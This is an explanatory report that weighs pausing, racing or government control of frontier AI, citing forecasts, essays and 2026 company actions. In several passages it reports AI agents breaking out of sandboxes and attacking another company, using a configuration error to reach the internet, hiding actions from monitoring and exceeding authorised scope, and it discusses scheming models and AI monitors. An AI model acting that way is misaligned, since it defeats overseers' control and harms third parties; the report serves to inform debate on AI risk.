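# Choosing between the default course, a pause and government intervention in the AI transition

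## The options and how they came to be written down as plans

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are openly trying to build AI that exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks. The AI transition is the period in which they or their competitors succeed and the rest of society adjusts. Governments can let the companies continue as they are, slow or stop the work (alone or by agreement with other governments), or take it over. A fairly small circle of researchers and forecasters expect this choice to come within a few years and think the present course may end very badly, so they have been writing the alternatives down as plans.

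Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think it might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. One fast route to superintelligence would be an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI far faster than human researchers do.

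Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Ordinary testing may miss it, because a capable enough system might notice that its aims differ from the intended ones and hide this until it no longer needs to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gave this explanation in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Concentration of power is a separate danger, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over a country or the world. It can arise even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. Kokotajlo said that nuclear weapons are of little use to a president who wants to become dictator at home, whereas superintelligence would be effective in domestic politics as in everything else. Barnett and Scher add two more dangers, misuse by malicious or careless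 people and war between great powers.

The default course is what happens if companies and governments go on roughly as they do now, with no deliberate change of direction. Even on this course, Barnett and Scher expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic weight. A contingency plan is a course of action worked out in advance for use if stated conditions arise. Scott Alexander wrote some of the text of the best-known recent example. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he justified the exercise with Milton Friedman's idea that real political change comes only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready when the crisis happens will shape the future.

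### A plan or a playbook

Whether anyone needs a plan depends in part on how bad the default course looks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this point in 2023, in reply to people who asked what the plan was for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. To him, the word "plan" suggested that failure was near-certain by default and that success depended on several goals nobody reaches by accident, as in founding a company. He thought AI risk was different because there was a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He considered that chance obviously not good enough, so he preferred a playbook, a set of moves that might each help, so that people can try several and do more of what works.

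Karnofsky's moves fell into four groups: alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend; standards and monitoring for AI companies; AI companies that are both successful and careful; and information security, above all against the theft of trained models. (Karnofsky disclosed that his wife is president of Anthropic, which bears on his case for careful companies.) Modest success with any of these would help a little, and great success with one could put the world in a very good position even if the other three went poorly.

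Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on the starting point. Suppose that four things must all go right, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance. The joint chance is 1 in 10,000, and doubling the chance of one of the four raises it only to 2 in 10,000. Now suppose that any one of the four is enough. The chance of success starts at about 34 per cent, and the same doubling raises it to about 42 per cent. Piecemeal work is therefore more useful when a single success is enough. If all four are needed, somebody has to organise all four, which is what people mean when they ask for a plan. Karnofsky knew that many people put the baseline so low that his moves looked doomed or irrelevant to them.

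Another reason to want a plan, which optimists can share, is that a policy's usefulness often depends on where the whole effort is heading. Incremental policy works well if there are many good intermediate goals that fit together, but Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, is not sure that there are. Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes the competing effects of export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The controls could lengthen America's lead over its nearest rival, leaving more time to spend on safety. China would have a strong incentive to seek a deal if it feared losing, but America would have less reason to grant one if it were confident of winning. Someone who wants to win the race and someone who wants an agreement could therefore disagree about whether the controls help. Marsh reports that opinions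 on this vary within the AI Futures Project.

### The informal plan of 2024

Before anyone published lettered plans, many safety researchers worked from an unwritten plan. *Have we already lost?*, a retrospective posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, describes that plan as its writer understood it in mid-2024.

The first step of the plan was to buy time. AI companies would voluntarily commit to holding back if their models became dangerous in specified ways, and governance measures would set similar red lines. A less welcome way to gain time was for someone to get many months ahead in the race and then use up that lead. Researchers would use the time to build AI powerful enough to help with research but not too powerful, and to find ways to align it or at least keep it under control. Makeshift techniques were acceptable because they only had to work for models that could, say, double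 or triple research productivity. People would then use the AI's labour to develop the technical and policy solutions that superintelligence would require. This last step received the least effort, and many hoped they could "wing it".

The plan's supporters thought halting AI development was infeasible in the immediate future, but that there might be political will for commitments that would allow pauses once the situation became truly dangerous. They thought humans had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without help. They also assumed they could specify the technical problems well enough to hand them to AI systems, even if those systems worked only on tasks that are easy to specify or check.

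These beliefs shaped where talent and money went. Much of both went to Anthropic, as a place to do technical research, pioneer voluntary commitments and gain influence over decisions about AI. People also worked on evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, because a conditional commitment only works if someone can tell whether its condition has been met. Some researchers developed alignment and control methods for existing models. Others explored approaches that were not yet feasible, hoping that AI labour would later make them so. One was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing by studying its internal parts.

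By the writer's account, the community largely did what it set out to do, but much of it went wrong. Many of the governance and policy plans failed, in ways that the writer says exposed their own naivety in 2024. AI progress was faster than the plan had allowed for. The community staked so much on Anthropic that it lost its independence. Several of the bolder technical research programmes produced little, and politics in the United States and abroad became unfavourable. The failed policies and faster progress both undermined the attempt to buy time, on which every later part of the plan depended. Even so, the writer answers no to the question in the title. Alignment by trial and error on real models has gone a fair bit better than expected, and governments outside the United States now look more likely to have some leverage.

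This account is one person's recollection, which the writer says they put together very quickly. A commenter objected that it describes the plan of Constellation, a research centre, rather than the whole field's. MIRI's history supports the objection. Barnett and Scher say MIRI turned from technical research towards policy and communications in mid-2023, and they favour the halt that the 2024 plan had set aside as infeasible.

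### The five courses of *AI 2040*

Marsh, a visiting fellow at Constellation who worked closely with the AI Futures Project, complained that strategists lacked a shared vocabulary. People argued about a Manhattan Project for AI, or a CERN for AI, without saying how the world would get into such an institution or how it would get out again. Inside the AI Futures Project the staff had taken to using letters, and the letters reached a wide public in July 2026 with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Its predecessor, *AI 2027*, was a scenario that ended either in human extinction or in an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes one course in detail and four others briefly. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists them, and in plain words they are these:

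- Plan A is a coordinated slowdown. The United States and China agree to develop AI more slowly and let each other check that they are keeping to the agreement.
- Plan B is sabotage. Without an agreement, the United States interferes with rival projects, China's above all, to gain a buffer of time.
- Plan C is to "burn the lead". The front-runner gets ahead and then spends its head start on safety work, roughly as in *AI 2027* but with somewhat more awareness of the danger.
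- Plan D is a race to superintelligence. To thezvi this is the path the world was on until recently and, for the most part, still is.
- Plan S is to shut development down. The authors sympathise with it but do not recommend it, because they expect such an agreement to be unstable and support for it hard to win.

Marsh's text uses the same letters with different meanings. In its Plan B, the American government builds a lead of at least a year, uses it for automated alignment research ("burning the lead"), and sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate. Its Plan C is a slowdown led by one or more companies with little government involvement. Marsh has no Plan S. From here on, this report uses the letters as *AI 2040* does.

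The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The choice between the courses comes around the 2028 American presidential election, as candidates propose increasingly bold ideas about AI, and the winner carries one of them out in 2029. Rodriguez and Cox report that the project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent. In Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo argued that it is still worth recommending what would be good to an audience that will probably not listen.

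The distinction is hard to keep in view because *AI 2040* is told as a year-by-year story, and a story needs events. Alexander describes its rule as being that the United States makes only good choices while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that serves its interests. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts, called the result an optimistic forecast and found it hard to tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. According to thezvi, many readers had the same trouble, and Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, referred them to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Alexander suggests using the scenario as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres, or weaker safety rules in order to compete with China, a voter can ask what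 outcome the proposal is meant to produce and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A.

### MIRI's four scenarios

Fourteen months earlier, Barnett and Scher had divided the possibilities differently. To organise about 400 research questions, they asked what would make each scenario viable, whether it could last, and how the world might move from it to another.

Barnett and Scher prefer the option called Off Switch and Halt, which has two stages. Countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work on demand. At some later point, they use those means to impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, possibly after decades of research. Barnett and Scher separate the two stages because they think people who see no need for a halt today can still agree that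 humanity should be able to stop if it decides to.

In the US National Project scenario, the US government races to develop advanced AI itself and tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In the Light-Touch scenario, private companies keep developing AI with limited government intervention, much as they do now. In the Threat of Sabotage scenario, AI advances slowly because countries threaten to interfere with their rivals' projects, and the threat alone may be enough to slow progress. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a similar arrangement in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

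The two lists match only in part.

| AI Futures Project | Nearest scenario in Barnett and Scher | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A, coordinated slowdown | Off Switch, without the full halt | Development continues under Plan A, at an agreed pace |
| Plan B, sabotage of rivals | Threat of Sabotage; in part US National Project | In Plan B one country sabotages to get time for itself; in MIRI's scenario the threats are mutual and slow everybody |
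| Plan C, spending the lead | US National Project if the government runs the leading project, Light-Touch if a company does | MIRI has no separate scenario for a leader that slows down to work on safety |
| Plan D, racing | Light-Touch; US National Project if the state does the racing | Plan D is about speed, Light-Touch about how little the government intervenes |
| Plan S, shutdown | Off Switch and Halt | MIRI treats the ability to stop as a goal in its own right |

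Plans A and S have separate rows, but they overlap because Plan A's pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by thezvi, doubts that Plan A would work as written but can imagine it producing the evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Plan A also borrows from the sabotage scenarios by including an arrangement for destroying data centres if the deal collapses.

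The US National Project is the worst fit. A reader commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that none of its many scenarios has the American government simply taking over the AI companies, although the political motives for doing so are strong and, in the reader's view, the legal authority exists. Parikh's list of five includes two courses that the other two lists don't offer as separate options. One is immunization, in which society builds defences against AI-enabled attacks faster than attackers can exploit the technology. The other is coproduction, in which several countries develop frontier AI in a joint venture. Both of the other lists mention defensive technology, but only as part of another course.

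One reader of Parikh's five categories replied that they would rather sort plans by how large a role companies and governments each play in development, which is useful for this decision. Companies can carry out Plans C and D without government help, Plan B or a national project needs only one government, and Plans A and S need at least two. Marsh expects every delay to make a deal harder to verify, because China is building up its own chip supply and the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing. But governments that act early can also act badly, through abuse, incompetence, poor timing or capture by the interests they are supposed to control. Marsh admits that even hiring AI experts into the federal government could make bad regulation more likely or help the executive gain control over the industry, though he considers this a minor worry. Anyone choosing among these courses therefore has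 to decide who should act, how early, and how much worse than the default course things would get if they acted badly.

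## How bad the default course looks, and to whom

It may be worth accepting the risk that a government acts badly if the default course is terrible, but not if it would probably turn out fine. People who follow AI closely disagree about which is the case, mostly because they differ on when superintelligence could arrive, how hard it is to align, whether faults will show before they do serious harm, and how far power will concentrate in the hands of whoever controls the systems.

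A rough calculation shows how these combine. It starts with the chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years. If it arrives, AI takes control when the system is misaligned and nobody catches this in time. Otherwise, a small group of people might still use AI to take control. The table applies this calculation to two imaginary people, using invented numbers.

| | Worried person | Relaxed person |
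|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within ten years | 80% | 30% |
| It is misaligned | 70% | 30% |
| Nobody catches the misalignment in time | 80% | 20% |
| If AI does not take control, a small group does | 30% | 10% |
| **Disaster within ten years** | **about 55%** | **about 5%** |

If the worried person accepted only the relaxed person's number for timing, their estimate would fall from 55 to 21 per cent. It would fall to 32 per cent if they changed only the number for catching faults, to 37 if they changed only the one for alignment, and to 48 if they changed only the one for power. Timing matters most here partly because the calculation covers only ten years, so a later arrival pushes some of the danger past that period without removing it. About three-fifths of the relaxed person's remaining risk comes from people seizing power, compared with about a fifth of the worried person's.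 In reality, the four numbers affect each other, since an early arrival leaves less time for alignment.

### When superintelligence could arrive

Rodriguez and Cox give Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028. In the full interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the two trends he mainly relies on is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete on its own. According to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, this length has grown exponentially for years. Kokotajlo thinks the growth is now faster than exponential, as *AI 2027* predicted, but this is hard to confirm because METR's tasks are too easy for the best models.

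The other trend is revenue. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year, and he expects AI with general human abilities to arrive well before revenue gets that high. If OpenAI's revenue kept roughly tripling each year, it would reach the relevant range by the early 2030s. Revenue seems the weaker evidence, since a company can grow very rich by automating the easier parts of many jobs. Kokotajlo also points out that people have repeatedly named barriers that would stop deep learning, and that each was overcome within a couple of years. The best remaining candidate is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. He thinks this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data.

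The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, found much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the expert panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent. This suggests about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' median date without that assumption would be later than 2050.

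Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because AI could automate AI research well before it outperformed good lawyers, accountants and managers at everything they do. But Kokotajlo expects automated research to quickly find whatever AI needs to do those other jobs. Someone who accepts his date for research and the institute's date for everything else must believe that this acceleration mostly won't happen. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

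Whether to support a plan as disruptive as Plan A depends almost entirely on how soon one expects superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wants people to take the plan seriously, but he says that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose it. He quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who would side with the plan's critics if he were confident that AI is a normal technology and would be closer to its supporters if he were confident of superintelligence by 2030. Buterin says he has no idea which is true. One reader of the blog suggested that a pause could make sense even without superintelligence, for example to hold back models capable of mass cyberattacks until governments had agreed on rules.

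### How hard alignment is

Early superintelligence would be less frightening if alignment were easy, but Kokotajlo thinks alignment will probably take more than a year. Developers may change the basic design of AI several times on the way to superintelligence, with many training runs for each design, and he expects they will sometimes have to stop and start again. Making AI safe also takes extra resources, including time, much as seat belts add to the cost of a car.

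Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve these problems even in a decade. He thinks a few years could plausibly be enough with a vast workforce of honest AI researchers that think a hundred times faster than people, but somebody would have to align those AIs first. He expects that nobody will solve the problems in time, and he thinks AIs are more likely than not to turn on us under current conditions. Even if governments carried out Plan A, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. These figures are his own judgements and he doesn't derive them from a model.

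Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is also worried but asks for much less time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two, used to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

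In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this the "operational excellence theory of alignment" and complained that Amodei asserts it rather than arguing for it. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project also disagreed, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he doesn't expect the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research to shorten this to a year or two.

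Who has to act depends on how much extra time alignment needs. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States might just be able to fit one extra year within that lead, but five years would far exceed it, which is why Lifland concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI and Harvard, is more hopeful than any of them. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he imagines AI systems helping to build their successors in a continuous process. He doubts that misalignment would stay constant, so he expects it to either grow or shrink as the systems improve. To illustrate with invented numbers, if misalignment fell by 20 per cent with each generation, about a tenth of it would be left after ten generations, while if it rose by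 20 per cent each time, it would be about six times its original level. Barak thinks developers can reduce misalignment through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but he says that this remains to be seen.

### Whether faults show before they do harm

Kokotajlo doubts that trial and error will be enough to make AI safe. Developers can fix the faults they see, but a capable system might hide the most dangerous ones. A long run of good test results would then be weak evidence of safety.

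Barak thinks present models have a milder problem, which he calls "bounded misalignment". A model may take an instruction too literally, cheat at a task, or ignore an obvious limit to finish it, but its failures are still related to the task. Models mostly don't pretend to do one thing while secretly pursuing a long-term goal of their own. If that is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI, because the monitor won't join the model it watches in a shared scheme. A monitor may miss some failures, but more monitoring will catch more of them, which it wouldn't do if all the monitors were colluding.

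He acknowledges the objection that models may already be scheming too well for anyone to notice. He proposes monitoring them throughout training, so that developers have a chance of catching scheming when it first appears and the model is still bad at it. He also thinks current models are capable enough for their record to be some evidence about scheming. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even the summary of its reasoning took up 125 pages. But he admits that testing for scheming will get harder as models become more aware of their situation, and he does not rule out that scheming will emerge.

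The best-known incident of 2026 gives some support to each view. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a difficult hacking exercise broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company, apparently to find the answers. This fits Barak's description, since the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score. Kokotajlo interprets the incident in much the same way and notes that its components were not new. He expects later failures to be more ambitious because companies will give AI larger and longer-term goals, such as annual profits or winning a war.

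The timing of the discovery favours Kokotajlo's view. According to the interviewer, it was Hugging Face that detected the attack, after the damage had begun. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more broadly and has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. These findings show that monitoring, on which Barak's argument depends, had gaps at one of the leading companies, though they are not evidence of secret long-term goals.

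### How far power would concentrate

Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies will do most of the world's work while privately choosing the values of their systems. He gave a small present-day example in which researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for advice on choosing between two jobs, and varied whether the better-paid one was at Anthropic or at OpenAI. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when it was at Anthropic. The difference wasn't huge, but Kokotajlo thinks a bias of this kind across millions of conversations could influence an election, and that the company could deny it.

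Once people no longer contribute to the economy or the army, they have less influence over their government, even if they keep the vote. Whoever controls AI systems could win a civil war once those systems design weapons, run factories and command robots. Kokotajlo says AI is very far from that point now but could reach it in a couple of years on the present trajectory.

Barak shares much of this fear, although he is relaxed about alignment. He doubts that a permanent underclass could last in a working democracy, because voters in serious economic pain would force the government to respond. He worries that democracy itself could fail. Officials told to pursue a government's opponents can leak, report wrongdoing or resign, but AI systems doing the same work would not. American law was not written with this in mind, and Congress and the courts have adapted to AI more slowly than the executive.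 Barak wouldn't rely on AI to refuse such orders, since a system working inside a classified facility rarely has the context to recognise a power grab. He would give powerful AI to the bodies that oversee government, and to journalists and citizens.

Which danger people fear most affects their choice of remedy more than their overall level of worry. People who mainly fear misuse or loss of control tend to want fewer people to have access to the most capable models, while those who mainly fear control by a small group want the models widely available. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind and whom thezvi quotes, thinks reactions to AI proposals depend less on how capable people expect AI to become than on whether they fear a takeover by AI, companies or governments. Buterin finds that position hard to maintain if superintelligence is near, because superintelligence would concentrate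 power, whoever held it.

### The case for muddling through

Many opponents of Plan A, including some who don't think AI is safe, think that companies, customers and governments will deal with problems as they appear, and that this works better than a grand design. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes the economic version of this argument in comments that thezvi reproduces. He says alignment has improved alongside capability, and he expects this to continue because people want products that follow instructions. He also asks what researchers could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos safe. Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking abilities, did not exist then. Tabarrok argues that not knowing what to do doesn't justify giving up property rights and handing power to new institutions.

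His question about 2023 is a good one, because much of an early pause might be wasted if safety research depends on having capable models to study. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2040*, replied that Plan A takes this into account by pausing only after AI has advanced quickly to the level of top human experts. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation is still to buy time.

His argument about products has a gap, though. As Barak explains in his essay, software is insecure partly because a security bug costs its developer nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Customers pay for an AI that follows instructions, but they can't pay extra for the absence of a hidden fault that neither they nor the seller can detect. Much of the damage from such a fault would also fall on people who never bought the product. So we can't infer much from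 the market's good record with visible alignment about the kind of fault that frightens Kokotajlo.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubts that AI research will run away. Better AI speeds up research, but each further improvement is harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months. If each later doubling takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, any number of doublings would in theory fit within 40 months. If each takes 40 per cent more time, the fifth doubling alone takes almost four years. Naam thinks returns to AI research diminish so steeply that a runaway driven by software alone is improbable. He would change his mind if he saw evidence of a fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AI that plausibly wanted to act against people. For now he favours third-party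 audits and more work on safety.

thezvi replied that there are plenty of good models in which a runaway is possible, and that the ones in *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* do not rely on software alone. There is now some testimony against Naam from inside the industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, and he attributed this partly to AI's growing role in building its successors. A chief executive has reasons to describe his technology as powerful, and a few fast months cannot show whether the pace will last. Still, Naam named a fast takeoff as something that would move him, and the claim is one that outsiders could check if companies published the right measurements.

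Krier objects to steering by a master plan. By thezvi's account, he considers muddling through the best strategy and observes that many measures resembling Plan A are already under way, even though people had predicted that the public would never wake up. If institutions do react to problems as they arise, a plan written years ahead could do harm by focusing on the wrong one. thezvi concedes that a mostly hands-off approach has served humanity remarkably well so far. He thinks it fails when AI outcompetes people at running things, because people would then hand over more and more decisions and be unable to take them back. He also argues that people who expect to muddle through should still work out their next options.

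The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A so implausible that he isn't sure where to start. He describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies something near omnipotence and people, like himself, who do not. One of thezvi's readers, who works on deploying AI in businesses, gave more concrete reasons for doubt. Legal liability, procurement, unwritten knowledge and organisational inertia all limit what a capable model can change, the reader argued, and companies have needed more people to deploy AI as the models have improved. Intelligence alone may not remove these obstacles, which is a good reason to expect a slower economic transformation. It is less reassuring about AI that breaks into other companies' systems, because an intruder doesn't need those companies to approve or adopt it.

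Barak argues that AI companies have so far spread the benefits of AI and taught people about its risks by releasing their best models widely and improving them in response to what happened. He worries that fear will end this practice and confine the strongest models to the laboratories and national security agencies, where failures can go unnoticed. The July attack began inside a company's own testing, which is roughly where he expects trouble. His most likely bad future is a "hot mess", in which job losses, safety incidents, panicky restrictions and international rivalry combine into a disaster with no single cause. Although he thinks things will more likely than not go well, he would not simply leave the companies alone, and he wants new laws, stronger defences and research on how to verify a pause.

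### What the companies did in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test muddling through, because they show how companies respond when something goes wrong and few rules apply. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and covered the training that prepares the latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

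In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

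*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. One signatory commented that a bad implementation could make things worse.

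Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents with more ability could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

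- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
- The democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

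He did not want to halt training, and he insisted that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Musk's approach would leave the most capable systems inside the laboratories, where Barak most fears silent failures.

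Outside the companies, Alberto found in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readings of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing to a proposal that was nowhere near enough. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but argued that the industry should not police itself, least of all led by the company winning the race.

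### Whether the pauses and pledges lasted

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the time to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents succeeded in ways OpenAI had not foreseen. They found unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, then disclosed the resumption on 23 October.

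Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed that line of products by perhaps two months. OpenAI released a successor, Astra 6.2, within weeks, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* in late November.

Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on evaluators six days after Amodei's essay, when it announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is also paying for its own evaluation, although it says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

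The arrangement with METR, which Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is more independent. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, and that METR may publish its assessments without approval, apart from limited redactions. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, and that OpenAI had not yet presented a plan of its own. By early December, OpenAI had announced at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

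On 30 November Amodei disclosed a further delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still not good enough in January.

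Amodei now says voluntary action is not enough. He wants federal law to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and some broader means of controlling the pace of frontier development. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its base models predict text, as one way for outsiders to follow the pace of progress. The legal requirements and the limits are still proposals, and companies have not yet reached the agreement on limits that was Amodei's second step in September.

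Supporters of muddling through can take encouragement from this. Companies in fierce competition stopped valuable work several times, abandoned a planned release and gave outsiders access. OpenAI found and fixed flaws that it would otherwise have carried into its next training runs. Anthropic's delay is the most interesting case for these supporters because the company says it acted before anything had gone wrong.

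People who expect the default course to end badly point out that the stoppages lasted days or weeks, while Amodei asks for a year or two and Lifland for many years. Separate stoppages also don't amount to an industry-wide pause, since a rival can keep training while one developer stops. Most of them followed a fault someone had noticed, so they are little evidence of how a company would respond to one that nobody could see. The longer record of voluntary promises is also poor. *Have we already lost?* says that many companies' safety policies never mention ending the deployment of a dangerous model, and Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause without adequate safeguards in February 2026.

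It is unclear whether Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, that new products kept shipping throughout the autumn, and that the public announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. METR's team has had access since October and should be able to say whether the security and alignment work was finished when pretraining begins.

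## What a pause buys and how long it should last

A pause is a deliberate stop or slowdown of frontier AI development, by one developer or many, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A halt is a pause that governments enforce internationally and mean to keep for decades or indefinitely. Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks, Amodei would like a year or two, and Lifland thinks the work to be done in a pause needs many years. Proposed lengths differ so widely because people disagree about what anyone would achieve in the extra time and what could go wrong in the meantime.

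### What the time is for

The most obvious use of extra time is to try again, which Kokotajlo expects developers will need to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to build an aligned system takes six months and has a 10 per cent chance of working. A developer with a year to spare gets two attempts and about a 19 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten years would allow twenty attempts and raise the chance to about 88 per cent. Extra attempts only help if the developer can tell success from failure. If a system can hide its faults, the developer may stop at the first one that looks good.

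More time would also let companies take expensive precautions. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander suggests that companies that weren't racing could keep AIs in data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades. They could also search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would monitor the systems and report anything suspicious to people. Developers would have no reason to rush towards models whose written reasoning people cannot read. Alexander admits that none of this would contain a true superintelligence. He intends it for AIs at about the level of the best human experts.

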